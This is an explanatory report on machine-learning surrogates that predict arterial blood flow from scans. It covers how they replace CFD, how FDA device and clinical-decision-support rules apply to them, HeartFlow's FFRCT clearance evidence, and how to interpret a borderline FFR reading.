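# Learned blood-flow simulators in cardiovascular care: regulation, evidence and oversight

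## What is a learned blood-flow predictor, and which decisions could it inform?

A learned blood-flow predictor is a machine-learning model that uses a medical scan to estimate how blood moves through a patient's arteries and how hard it presses and rubs on their walls. Engineers have long made the same estimates with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), in which a computer solves the equations of fluid motion on a model of the vessel. CFD usually takes several hours, while a learned predictor takes seconds or minutes. The predictor is trained on the results of many CFD simulations, and occasionally on measurements, and is then used in place of CFD. Research papers often call it a surrogate. The reference solver is the conventional program that produces the predictor's training data or the results used to measure its errors.

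Doctors want these numbers because a scan shows an artery's shape, which is an imperfect guide to the forces inside it. Measuring pressure directly requires threading a catheter or wire into the vessel, and the friction of blood against the vessel wall is even harder to measure in a living person.

### From scan to decision

The learned model takes over only one of the several steps between a scan and a decision. *Computational fluid dynamics modelling in cardiovascular medicine* (Morris, Narracott and colleagues, 2015) divides simulation into seven stages, from imaging to validation. A CT scan of a 73-year-old man with an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of the belly, can illustrate these stages. *svMultiPhysics* (Dave, Codoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source reference solver and its use on this scan.

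The first step is segmentation, which turns the scan into a geometry by tracing the boundary between the blood and everything else. Software can do much of this, though according to *Applications of Computational Fluid Dynamics in Congenital Heart Disease* someone usually has to correct the outline by hand. Dave and colleagues also cut away the smaller branches, leaving a tube with one inlet at the top and two outlets, one for each leg. Errors at this stage carry through to the final result. In a straight pipe with steady flow, the pressure lost to friction varies with the inverse fourth power of the radius, so an outline drawn 5 per cent too narrow raises the computed loss by about 23 per cent with any kind of solver.

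The team then set the boundary conditions, the flows and pressures assumed where the modelled segment begins and ends. These matter because the heart above the segment and the legs below it still affect the flow. At the inlet, the team imposed a standard curve of flow over one heartbeat. At each outlet, it attached a simple mathematical model of the arteries further down, made of two resistances and an elastic reservoir. It tuned these models to the man's cuff pressure (122 over 74) and to the flow measured by MRI, about 63 cubic centimetres a second. Many patients have no such MRI. Morris and colleagues list patient data, population data, physical models and assumptions as possible sources of boundary conditions, and the final coloured map looks much the same whichever source is used.

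The flow calculation comes next. It uses the Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid, which express two laws. Conservation of mass means that blood must leave any small region at the same rate as it enters. Conservation of momentum means that a parcel of blood speeds up, slows down or turns according to the pressure differences across it and the viscous drag of the blood around it. The equations are non-linear because moving blood carries its own momentum along with it, and nobody can solve them exactly for a vessel of realistic shape. The solver therefore divides the vessel into small cells and the heartbeat into short time steps, and searches for pressures and velocities that satisfy both laws closely enough in every cell at every step.

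For the 73-year-old's aorta, that meant about 1.5 million cells and steps of one millisecond, so nearly a thousand steps per heartbeat. The simulation has to run for several heartbeats because it starts with the blood at rest and no pressure in the vessel, and the elastic reservoirs at the outlets take time to fill. Dave and colleagues estimate that the average pressure changes by less than 1 mmHg (millimetre of mercury, the unit of a blood-pressure cuff) from one beat to the next after about eight beats. Their solver took 104 seconds to run twenty steps on 128 processor cores. At that pace, eight beats would take roughly eleven hours, though probably somewhat less in practice, since steps run faster once the flow has developed. Simulating flexible walls takes much longer. Morris and colleagues cite a simulation of the aorta that took 6.6 hours with rigid walls and 145 hours with moving ones.

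The solver outputs a pressure and a velocity for every cell at every instant. That is too much to use directly, so software reduces it to a few derived quantities, which a clinician weighs alongside everything else known about the patient. For this man, the clinician would start with the diameter of his aneurysm. *Integrated multidisciplinary approach to aneurysm hemodynamic analysis* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 5.5 cm as the diameter beyond which an abdominal aneurysm particularly calls for surgery.

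### The quantities on the report

Wall shear stress is the frictional force of flowing blood on the vessel wall, per unit of area. It equals the blood's viscosity multiplied by the rate at which speed rises with distance from the wall, so it depends on a very thin layer of flow. Garnier, Jeken-Rico and colleagues simulated aneurysms in the brain's arteries in *Graph Deep Learning for Intracranial Aneurysm Blood Flow Simulation and Risk Assessment* (2025), and made the first layer of mesh cells at the wall 20 micrometres thick to capture this stress.

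The oscillatory shear index (OSI) describes how much that friction changes direction. At some places on the wall it pulls steadily forward through the whole heartbeat; at others it swings back and forth. Writing τ for the wall shear stress, with its direction, and integrating over one beat:

OSI = ½ × (1 − |∫ τ dt| / ∫ |τ| dt)

A pull that never changes direction gives 0, and one that cancels itself out over the beat gives 0.5.

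Pressure loss is the fall in pressure between two points along a vessel, typically on either side of a narrowing. *Virtual Hemodynamic Assessment of Coronary Lesions* attributes it mostly to friction and to the energy that blood loses in swirling eddies where the vessel widens again. The loss from friction grows roughly in proportion to flow, and the loss from eddies grows roughly with the square of flow, so a narrowing that seems harmless at rest can matter during exercise.

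Fractional flow reserve (FFR) applies the same idea to the coronary arteries, which feed the heart muscle. It is the pressure beyond a narrowing divided by the pressure before it, at maximal flow. If the pressure is 96 mmHg before the narrowing and 72 mmHg beyond it, the FFR is 0.75. A value of 0.80 or less is usually taken to mean that the narrowing restricts the muscle's blood supply. Cardiologists measure FFR with a pressure-sensing wire. CT-derived FFR, which companies already sell, estimates it from a CT scan without the wire.

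### What the learned model replaces

A learned flow predictor takes the outline and the boundary conditions and returns the flow, or the derived quantities, without solving the equations cell by cell. Yevtushenko, Goubergrits and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling blood flow in patients with heart valve disease using deep learning*, developed one for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. They built surface models of the valve and aorta from the CT scans of 103 patients, simulated flow at several rates for each, and trained a network on the results. For a new patient, the network takes the flow rate and the shape of each cross-section along the vessel's centreline, and returns the average pressure and wall shear stress at each point.

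The earlier steps did not change, and a person still adjusted the valve leaflets by hand. The team calculated the flow rate from the change in the heart chamber's volume during the beat, but the scans captured that change for only 67 of the 103 patients. For the other 36, the team drew a plausible value at random. This is sensible for training a network, but a decision about a patient's care requires that patient's actual flow rate.

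Garnier and colleagues report that the reference solver takes three to four hours per brain aneurysm, while their network takes under a minute on a single graphics processor, or under ten minutes including segmentation and meshing. Producing the training data and training the network took about 20 days, and they estimate that the time saved over about a hundred cases makes up for this.

Designs differ mainly in how much physics the builder puts in by hand:

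- A graph network treats the mesh as a web of linked points that pass information to one another. The one that Garnier and colleagues built predicts the velocities a hundredth of a second ahead, then takes its own prediction as the next starting point until the heartbeat is complete.
- A neural operator learns the mapping from a whole input, such as a vessel's shape or an inflow curve, to a whole flow field. *A Bifurcation-Based Domain Decomposition Method with Neural Operators for Blood Flow Simulation* (2026) applies one branching by branching to a tree of 55 arterial segments, and reuses it without retraining when some segments are missing. *A point-based residual Kolmogorov-Arnold network for haemodynamic parameter prediction* (2026) borrows the idea, with one part of the network for the vessel's shape and another for the inflow.
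- A physics-informed network has the flow equations in its training. As Lwele and Chikweto (2026), in *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches*, explain, the training penalty includes the amount by which the predicted flow violates conservation of mass and momentum at sampled points, which helps when measurements are sparse, though training becomes unstable in complicated three-dimensional vessels.
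- A hybrid keeps a simplified physical model and learns only its parameters. Rubio, Darve and Marsden (2026), in *Accelerated Patient-Specific Hemodynamic Simulations with Hybrid Physics-Based Neural Surrogates*, model the arteries as an electrical circuit, with pressure as voltage and flow as current, and use small networks to set each resistance from the vessel's geometry.

A tool's design limits which decisions it can inform. The hybrid runs in a fraction of a second and an engineer can inspect every resistance in it, but it gives only total flow and average pressure at each junction. That may be enough for judging a narrowing, but it doesn't show the shear stress on one side of an aneurysm. Accuracy varies with the design, the vessel and the quantity being predicted, and Lwele and Chikweto warn that models trained on a narrow range of cases may fail outside it.

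### Two decisions

One use is comparing options before an operation. Li, Dorn and colleagues (2026), in *SDFStent*, studied patients born with heart defects whose narrowed arteries needed a stent, a metal mesh tube that holds a vessel open. A stent is permanent, so a doctor cannot try one size and then another. Their software reshapes a model of the patient's vessel as a chosen stent would, which took 1.5 seconds on their test case. Doctors also need to know how much pressure loss would remain. For a narrowed aorta, a loss above 10 mmHg at rest is an important threshold in considering treatment; for a narrowed branch of the lung artery, the common figure is 20 mmHg. Simulating the blood flow to estimate this loss took about an hour per case on two 48-core computers, even when simplified to steady flow and rigid walls. Comparing six stents would take most of a working day on that equipment,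 and a learned flow predictor could remove that wait.

The other use is judging whether an aneurysm may rupture. Garnier and colleagues report that 2–3 per cent of adults have a brain aneurysm, often without symptoms, and that rupture kills or severely disables more than three-quarters of patients. Treatment is also risky. Doctors already use a score called PHASES, which estimates the five-year risk of rupture from six factors (population, blood pressure, age, aneurysm size, earlier bleeding and location). The estimates range from below 0.5 per cent to about 18 per cent. Predicted shear stress might improve them.

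Predictions for stenting are easier to check than predictions of rupture. After a stent goes in, a catheter can measure the pressure loss within the hour and show whether the prediction was right. No such check exists for rupture, which is rare and may come years later, and researchers dispute how blood flow leads to it. Fan and colleagues describe one hypothesis that blames high shear stress, which damages the vessel's lining, and another that blames low shear stress, which is associated with inflammation and a slow weakening of the wall. Both may be right at different stages of an aneurysm's growth. Garnier and colleagues compute a risk score from their predicted flows, but they offer it as a way to compare the network with the reference solver and say it is not a predictor of rupture. Even if a network matched its reference solver perfectly, it would still be unclear whether its predicted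 flows could be used to predict rupture.

### What "real time" can mean

Papers on learned predictors often promise answers in real time, and the phrase covers at least three situations.

With a fast blood-flow predictor, a patient can get a result during a clinic visit, before going home. *Digital twins and simulations in transcatheter coronary and structural heart interventions* (Skalidis, Stalikas and colleagues, 2025) puts the routine turnaround of CT-derived FFR at about one to four hours, so a ten-minute pipeline would be a clear gain.

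During a procedure, the patient is on the table with a catheter in place, so the total time to a result matters. Skalidis and colleagues report that products estimating FFR from X-ray images taken during the procedure take under five minutes. A network that answers in one second saves little time if someone must first spend twenty minutes correcting an outline of the artery.

Continuous monitoring needs a stream of new data. *Definitions and Characteristics of Patient Digital Twins Being Developed for Clinical Use*, a review of computer models meant to represent individual patients, found two largely separate families. Models built from hospital scans contain detailed anatomy but are generally run once, while models fed by wearable sensors update continuously but contain little or no anatomy. Some work tries to combine the two. *Feel the force* describes a model of abdominal aortic aneurysm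 that runs on a pulse waveform recorded without surgery, and *Digital twins in healthcare* describes a method that covers 4.5 million heartbeats, about six weeks at 70 beats a minute, by simulating 1,160 representative stretches of flow. Laudenzi, Cucino and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting in-hospital indicators from wearable-derived signals for cardiovascular and respiratory disease monitoring*, tested learned monitoring on virtual subjects only, and *Patient-specific digital twins in aortic disease* describes continuous recalibration as a long-term vision. A faster flow predictor does not change this much, because the model still shows the aneurysm as it was at the last scan. For now, monitoring an aneurysm would mean running the predictor again at each follow-up scan.

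### The American regulatory vocabulary

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. How it regulates a product depends largely on the product's intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. A label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" makes a narrower claim, which can affect the scalpel's classification. Similarly, the same network could be marketed as a tool for displaying estimated pressure in the aorta or as a tool for choosing which aneurysms to repair, and the risk to a patient from a wrong answer would depend on which use the maker chose.

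The FDA classifies devices by risk. Its *How to Study and Market Your Device* assigns the least risky devices to class I, where general rules on registration, manufacturing and labelling apply. Moderate-risk devices go in class II, which can add special controls, meaning evidence and labelling requirements specific to that type of device. Class III covers devices that sustain life, are implanted or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. These need premarket approval, the most demanding route, for which the maker must supply valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most class II devices instead need 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold, called the predicate. A new kind of device with no predicate can go through De Novo classification if its risk is low or moderate. According to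 FDA slides, a successful De Novo request creates a new device type, and the product can then serve as the predicate for later ones, so the special controls that the agency writes for the first product also apply to those that follow.

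## Does United States law treat such a tool as a medical device?

A flow predictor that works from a patient's scan is a medical device under United States law, though a simpler tool that uses only numbers from the patient's record may be exempt from regulation. This distinction comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed some software from the legal definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides by two FDA officials, lists five exempt kinds. Four cover hospital administration, healthy-lifestyle products, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of data. The fifth is clinical decision support, which is software that helps a clinician make decisions about a patient. It is the only exemption a flow predictor could plausibly qualify for.

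To qualify, software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026, gives the FDA's current interpretation of them. It replaced a version of 6 January and differs only in deleting leftover references to urgent decisions. Guidance is the agency's opinion of what the law means and doesn't bind anyone, so a maker may take a different approach that satisfies the statute.

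### The four criteria

In plain words, and with short names for use below, the criteria are:

1. Images and signals: the maker must not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. Medical information: the software must display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
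3. Recommendation: the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Independent review: the software must let that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

Most flow predictors are devices under the image criterion. The FDA counts CT, X-ray, ultrasound and MRI pictures as medical images, and it holds that software that takes one as input remains a device. Enhancing an image, measuring something in it and identifying a structure in it all count as processing or analysis. Segmentation, which outlines an artery from a scan before the flow is calculated, does at least two of these.

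The FDA's list of device examples almost certainly covers such a tool. It includes software that analyses CT images "to compute and/or approximate fractional flow reserve", to judge whether a narrowing starves the heart muscle of oxygen. The FDA finds that this software fails the criterion on images because it analyses one, the criterion on medical information because a scan is not medical information in the statute's sense, and the criterion on recommendations because it returns a specific diagnostic result. The example does not depend on how the software calculates its number, so it applies equally to a full simulation and a neural network that approximates the answer. The agency had already given coronary simulation software its own device classification.

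A maker that split the product to get round this would probably have a weak argument. One company's program, already legally on the market, would trace the artery, and a separate flow predictor would receive only the finished outline. The FDA generally accepts the results of legally marketed devices as medical information, provided that people use those devices as labelled. But its examples are results such as a blood pressure of 120/80, a potassium level or a radiologist's written finding, and a mesh of many thousands of points is very different from these. The agency also treats software that interprets the clinical meaning of an image as image analysis, and one of its device examples, software that builds three-dimensional models for planning bone or dental surgery, covers "images and other data obtained from a radiological device". None of its examples matches the split arrangement exactly,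 so a maker could still try the argument.

Continuous measurements raise the same problem as images. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, and says that isolated readings, such as routine vital signs at a clinic visit, generally do not form one. It admits that the two shade into each other. Its examples help to locate the border:

- Hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen form a pattern, and so do readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes.
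- A series of blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, forms a pattern when software uses 24 hours of them to estimate the size of a heart attack.
- Daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure from a wearable product apparently do not. The agency lists software that uses them to predict hospital admission for heart failure as a device, but only for failing on recommendation and independent review, and it tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion not mentioned.
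- A lung patient's average number of steps per day does not, and software that uses it to suggest follow-up options can be exempt.

### Single answers and urgent decisions

As the FDA reads the recommendation criterion, software meets it by giving a list of treatment options, ranked or unranked, but not by returning one specific diagnosis, treatment or directive. This is awkward when only one option is clinically appropriate, so since January 2026 the agency has exercised enforcement discretion in those cases. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements if the software meets the other three criteria, although the software is still legally a device.

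That distinction matters to anyone investing in such a product because enforcement discretion is policy and may not last from one administration to the next, as lawyers at Covington point out in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). They also note that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". The policy does not cover software that advises patients or their families directly, which the agency continues to treat as a device, subject to its other policies.

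To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that the maker state in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the maker developed the algorithm, which patients supplied the data and what the clinical validation found. The software should also tell the clinician when an input is missing or looks wrong. In the agency's mammogram example, the maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten hospitals and clinics, described its purpose and users clearly, and gave the doctor a list of options with time to consider them. The agency still calls the software a device because the doctor could not find out which items from the record the algorithm used, whether the training and test data were independent of each other, or which variables had led to the advice for this patient.

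Disclosure does not help a clinician who has no time to read it. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, and considers it worse when a decision is urgent. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the independent-review criterion.

Its clearest example is a pair of calculators that use the same inputs: weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. The agency intends to exercise enforcement discretion over the one that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but to regulate the one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing on 11 March, Deoras explained that the 24-hour version leaves the clinician too little time to consider the basis of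 the prediction. He added that software warning of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail.

So 24 hours is an example, not a legal limit. The test is how long the clinician has to decide, which depends more on the decision than on the forecast. The agency exercises enforcement discretion over a calculator of the chance of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant when doctors use it to plan, but not over software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to trigger immediate care. Deoras also said that an intensive-care setting does not by itself make software a device, and that even an alert can be exempt if the clinician has time to weigh the reasons behind it. The agency has given no figure in hours or days. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), two lawyers, complain in their commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that a developer cannot tell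 which prediction window would bring a product under review.

### Three imaginary products

Suppose a company wants to sell three tools. The surgical planner takes a CT scan of a narrowed aorta and shows the pressure loss that would remain after each of several possible repairs. The rupture alarm continuously monitors the blood pressure of a patient with an aortic aneurysm and alerts a doctor when it calculates that the wall is close to failing. The rupture calculator returns the chance of rupture over the next five years after a doctor types in the aneurysm diameter from a radiologist's report, the patient's age and one blood-pressure reading from the clinic.

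| Criterion | Surgical planner | Rupture alarm | Rupture calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and signals | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Medical information | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Recommendation | Arguable | Fails | Fails, with possible enforcement discretion |
| Independent review | Could meet | Fails | Depends on the method and its disclosure |
| Likely position | Regulated device | Regulated device | Device that the FDA may leave alone |

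The planner fails the criterion on medical images because it analyses a CT scan. Its maker could fairly argue that it meets the criterion on recommendations, because a table of repairs looks like a list of options. When the FDA discusses software that ranks possible diagnoses from an image, it objects to the use of the image and not to the ranking. But it regards the models for planning bone and dental surgery as a treatment directive. Independent review is also feasible, since a planned repair leaves clinicians days or weeks to think, though the company would have to be far more open about its network than the maker in the mammogram example. Winning both arguments would not change the outcome, because enforcement discretion covers only products that fail on recommendation alone, and the planner would still be analysing a CT scan.

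The alarm's position is worse because it fails all four criteria. Streaming pressure is a pattern from a measuring system, an alarm is a specific output, and a doctor told that an aorta is about to burst has no time to study training data. The alarm would still be a device if it used ordinary patient information instead. The FDA's device examples include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis from such information and raises an alarm, which the FDA says fails the criteria on recommendations and independent review. Software that used only occasional clinic readings and suggested that the doctor consider several follow-up options over the coming weeks could conceivably meet all four criteria, but it would no longer be an alarm.

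The calculator is the hard one to classify. Its closest relatives among the agency's examples are the cardiovascular calculator and the lung-transplant calculator, and the agency exercises enforcement discretion for both. A radiologist has already determined the diameter, and a single cuff reading is not a pattern. A five-year horizon also normally leaves time to consider the result. Even so, the calculator's status is doubtful in several respects.

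The tool would count as a medical device if the company added a feature that reads the scan and measures the aneurysm automatically, because it would then be analysing an image. The FDA makes the same distinction in another example: software may summarise a radiologist's findings, but it comes under oversight if it also generates the findings or makes measurements. Entering repeated diameters to show growth probably does not change the tool's status if they come from yearly visits, though the FDA has not addressed this case.

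Deoras confirmed at the FDA briefing that enforcement discretion can cover software that outputs one risk score, "where providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate". The maker of a tool that gives rupture risk as a single percentage would have to justify that choice without a definition of "clinically appropriate".

The method also matters. A calculator that looks up a published table of rupture rates can show the doctor the table and the study behind it. A trained network needs much more explanation, especially if it includes a learned flow model that estimates wall stress in an idealised aneurysm of the given diameter and converts that stress into a risk. Researchers still dispute how blood flow leads to rupture. The FDA does not extend enforcement discretion to a version of the lung-transplant calculator that uses data sources "not well-understood and accepted for the stated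 clinical use". That example does not fit perfectly, because computed stress is an intermediate result and not an input, but a reviewer could easily raise the same objection and add that few doctors could judge the stress figure for themselves.

The statute also limits the exemption in two ways, which the FDA mentions in a footnote. Software that meets the legal test for class III, the highest-risk class, remains a device even if it meets the four criteria. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring a software function back under regulation, after notice and a comment period, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. A wrong answer about rupture could certainly have such consequences, but the FDA's examples of software it treats leniently involve deaths and heart attacks, so the seriousness of the disease does not seem to be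 enough for such a finding.

Of the three products, only the calculator has a realistic chance of avoiding review, because it does not use the shape of the patient's artery. A tool that does use the shape, as a flow predictor must to be useful, counts as a device. A company could sell the calculator and the planner in one package, but the FDA would still assess the planner as a device function within it.

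### What changed from 2022, and who objects

The calculator would have had no such chance under the previous policy. In the September 2022 version of *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output that failed the recommendation criterion. It considered urgency under the same criterion and offered no enforcement discretion for single answers. In 2026 the agency deleted the statement about risk scores and moved its discussion of urgency and automation bias to the independent review criterion. Its list of device examples no longer includes software that flags possible opioid addiction or software that picks out a specific cancer drug. For independent review, the agency now accepts a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and warns against information overload.

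None of this helps the surgical planner. The FFR example appears in both versions and fails the same three criteria in each. Covington judges that the revision is not a fundamental deregulation, and moving urgency from one criterion to another has little practical effect, because software that fails any one of the four is not exempt. Not all commentators describe the change accurately. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* states that software that gives a single recommendation can now count as exempt decision support, whereas the FDA says that such software fails the criteria and that the agency will choose not to act.

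Industry objected to the guidance before the FDA revised it. King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the 2022 tests for risk scores, urgency and single options had no basis in the statute, which requires only that software support or provide recommendations. In BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the regulatory attorney Brad Thompson made the same objection to the urgency test. According to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*, an industry coalition petitioned the agency in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. The FDA refused in January 2025 and defended its positions, but loosened some of them a year later. Cooley adds that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. That criticism of the citation is fair, but it does not show that hurried doctors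 check software carefully, and research on over-reliance extends well beyond that article.

Supporters of a lighter approach say that Congress did not mean to regulate tools that assist a professional's judgment as devices. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* makes this case, but its list of the four statutory conditions for exemption omits the exclusion of software that analyzes images and signals, and adds a duty to disclose failure modes that is not in the statute. The omission is decisive for flow predictors, because the rule that software reading a CT scan is a device comes from Congress. That rule would hold even if the FDA overreached in 2022 on every disputed point.

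Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) warned that many generative AI tools that probably needed the agency's permission before, such as those that suggest diagnoses, could now reach clinics without its vetting. They are mainly concerned about AI that operates on its own and about how information passes from AI to doctors. The rupture calculator is a far simpler tool, but it could escape review in the same way. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too conservative in overseeing low-risk software, but they also worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. They find it unusual that the agency made such changes without first asking for public comment.

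### Software that a hospital builds for itself

Many flow predictors begin in university hospitals, and some may never become commercial products. None of the four criteria depends on who wrote the software, so they apply equally to a hospital's own program that reads CT scans and to a company's. Federal regulations do exempt licensed practitioners, including physicians, dentists and optometrists, from registering devices they make solely for use in their own practice. It is much less clear whether this exemption covers a hospital system in which hundreds of doctors share one network.

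Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an October 2026 report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. He thinks the law should neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts whom the society interviewed supported the plan. It remains a proposal, and a hospital with a scan-based predictor would be unwise to assume that building it in-house takes it outside the device rules.

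### Action up to December 2026

Congress had not changed the four criteria by December 2026. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), a June opinion piece in RealClearHealth, notes that Senate appropriators asked the FDA in 2025 to assess whether it has the legal tools to regulate clinical AI. The request did not include a new rule.

The FDA has concentrated on generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions for public comment, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One idea in the paper is to scale risk by how independently the software acts, but the paper proposes no change of policy. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA reasons that methods designed for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative systems. A typical flow predictor is the older kind of software, because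 it takes in one vessel with its boundary conditions and gives the same answer each time for the same inputs.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general is more relevant to flow predictors. It covers what makers should submit before sale and how they should manage a model afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, and that the FDA invited comments on those priorities until 30 November.

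## What did the FDA require of blood-flow simulators already on the market?

The FDA has allowed companies to sell several programs that estimate blood flow from medical images. The first was HeartFlow's FFRCT, which uses CFD to estimate FFR from CT scans. No similar product existed to serve as a predicate, so HeartFlow made a De Novo request in November 2013, and the FDA granted it a year later. The decision created a new type of class II device, now regulated under 21 CFR 870.1415. The FDA has since cleared a neural network under the same rule.

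### The HeartFlow decision

The FDA's decision summary, transcribed by Innolitics, describes a product that works more like a laboratory service than a program on a doctor's computer. The hospital sends the scan to HeartFlow, whose analysts use the software to model the coronary arteries and simulate the blood flow. The doctor receives a report with the arteries coloured by estimated FFR. The product was for stable patients with symptoms of coronary disease, and doctors were to consider the result alongside the patient's history and other tests.

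HeartFlow's laboratory evidence was modest. For the solver, the company relied on earlier studies of technology it had licensed, which compared computed velocities with those measured by laser and flow-sensitive MRI in a physical model of a vessel, in both steady and pulsing flow. The FDA accepted these comparisons as quantitative evidence for the method. It gave less weight to published animal experiments because animals' coronary arteries aren't diseased in the way human ones are.

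Because analysts help produce every result, HeartFlow also tested how much results varied when different analysts processed the same scan and when one analyst processed it more than once. Some tests deliberately used the worst acceptable images, heavily diseased arteries and analysts with minimal training. The FDA found the variation acceptable, though its summary gives no figures.

HeartFlow ran three clinical studies, two of them on earlier versions of the software. One of these two, DeFACTO, compared the software with a pressure wire in 252 stable patients at 17 centres in 2010 and 2011. Its goal was a per-patient accuracy with a lower confidence limit above 70 per cent, but the results, published in JAMA in 2012, fell short. The FDA treated DeFACTO as supporting data only, because the study had tested an outdated version of the software.

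The decision rested on the third study, HeartFlowNXT (NXT), which ran at 11 sites in Canada, Europe and Asia in 2012 and 2013. All 254 patients in the analysis were already due for invasive angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries taken using a catheter. Cardiologists measured FFR with a wire in 484 vessels, and an independent laboratory reviewed the measurements. For both methods, an FFR of 0.80 or less counted as disease. The software identified 83.5 per cent of the vessels that were diseased by the wire measurement (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 85.8 per cent of the others (specificity). One paragraph of the FDA's summary swaps these two figures, evidently by mistake.

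The lower confidence limits were 75.3 and 81.5 per cent, against targets of 65 and 55 that HeartFlow had set itself. The FDA had not agreed to those targets, because the study took place outside the United States, but it accepted the results because they were so far above them.

The comparison with existing practice was probably more persuasive. A doctor can also judge a CT scan by eye and treat any narrowing of more than 50 per cent as suspicious. The percentages in the summary correspond to these numbers of patients:

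| Method | Restricted flow found (of 80 patients) | False alarms (of 174 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan read by eye | 75 | 115 |
| FFRCT | 69 | 37 |

The software therefore spared 78 people a false alarm but missed six more who had restricted flow. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to those six. The FDA noted that a missed narrowing could lead to a heart attack or death, and a false alarm to an unnecessary procedure with serious risks. NXT could not measure either harm because the results stayed blinded during the study.

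### The patients left out

NXT included no Black patients, and only 1.2 per cent of its patients were Hispanic. The FDA expected Black and Hispanic patients to have more calcium in their arteries, which can degrade a CT image. HeartFlow therefore used DeFACTO's American patients to check accuracy at different calcium scores, and the simulator remained accurate at scores below 1,000. The agency still doubted that the results would apply to people who were not already due to have an angiogram.

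The approved labelling lists many groups in whom the software had not been evaluated, including people with a suspected heart attack or unstable angina, a heart attack in the previous 30 days, earlier bypass surgery, complex congenital heart disease or a body mass index above 35. It also lists metal stents, pacemaker leads, artificial valves and excessive calcium, because they can degrade the scan. The software greys out any vessel narrower than 1.8 mm and marks it as unavailable.

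Patients who needed urgent assessment were also excluded, because unstable patients had not been studied and HeartFlow's reports, which were due on a contractual timetable, could arrive late. A learned predictor that produces results in seconds removes the delay, but a maker that wanted to sell one to emergency departments would still need data from emergency patients.

### What a reported 0.78 means

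HeartFlow's report to the doctor included a table of the average error in NXT for each range of results. For readings from 0.76 to 0.80, the average error was −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If a patient's report gives 0.78, which counts as restricted flow, how likely is a pressure wire to show restricted flow too?

The answer depends on the sign convention, which the table doesn't define. If the error is the software's value minus the wire's, the software reads low and the wire should average 0.78 + 0.03 = 0.81. If the error is the wire's value minus the software's, the wire should average 0.75. The data point to the first convention. The software produced 37 false alarms and only 11 misses, as it would if it tended to read low, although the surplus of patients without restricted flow could explain part of that difference. The better evidence is that the average error is largest,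 at −0.05, for software readings of 0.70 or less. Some of those readings are low by chance, so the wire should give higher values on average, and it does so only under the first convention.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, the cut-off of 0.80 is 0.125 standard deviations below the expected wire value of 0.81. The chance that the wire measurement is 0.80 or less is therefore about 45 per cent, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from about 42 to 48 per cent. The opposite sign convention would give 73 per cent.

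So a report of 0.78 is close to a coin toss, even though it falls on the "diseased" side of the line. The same calculation for other readings shows where the test is informative:

| Reported value | Average error ± standard deviation | Expected wire value | Chance that the wire reads 0.80 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.05 ± 0.11 | 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.73 | −0.04 ± 0.12 | 0.77 | 60% |
| 0.78 | −0.03 ± 0.08 | 0.81 | 45% |
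| 0.83 | −0.04 ± 0.07 | 0.87 | 16% |
| 0.88 | −0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.91 | 3% |

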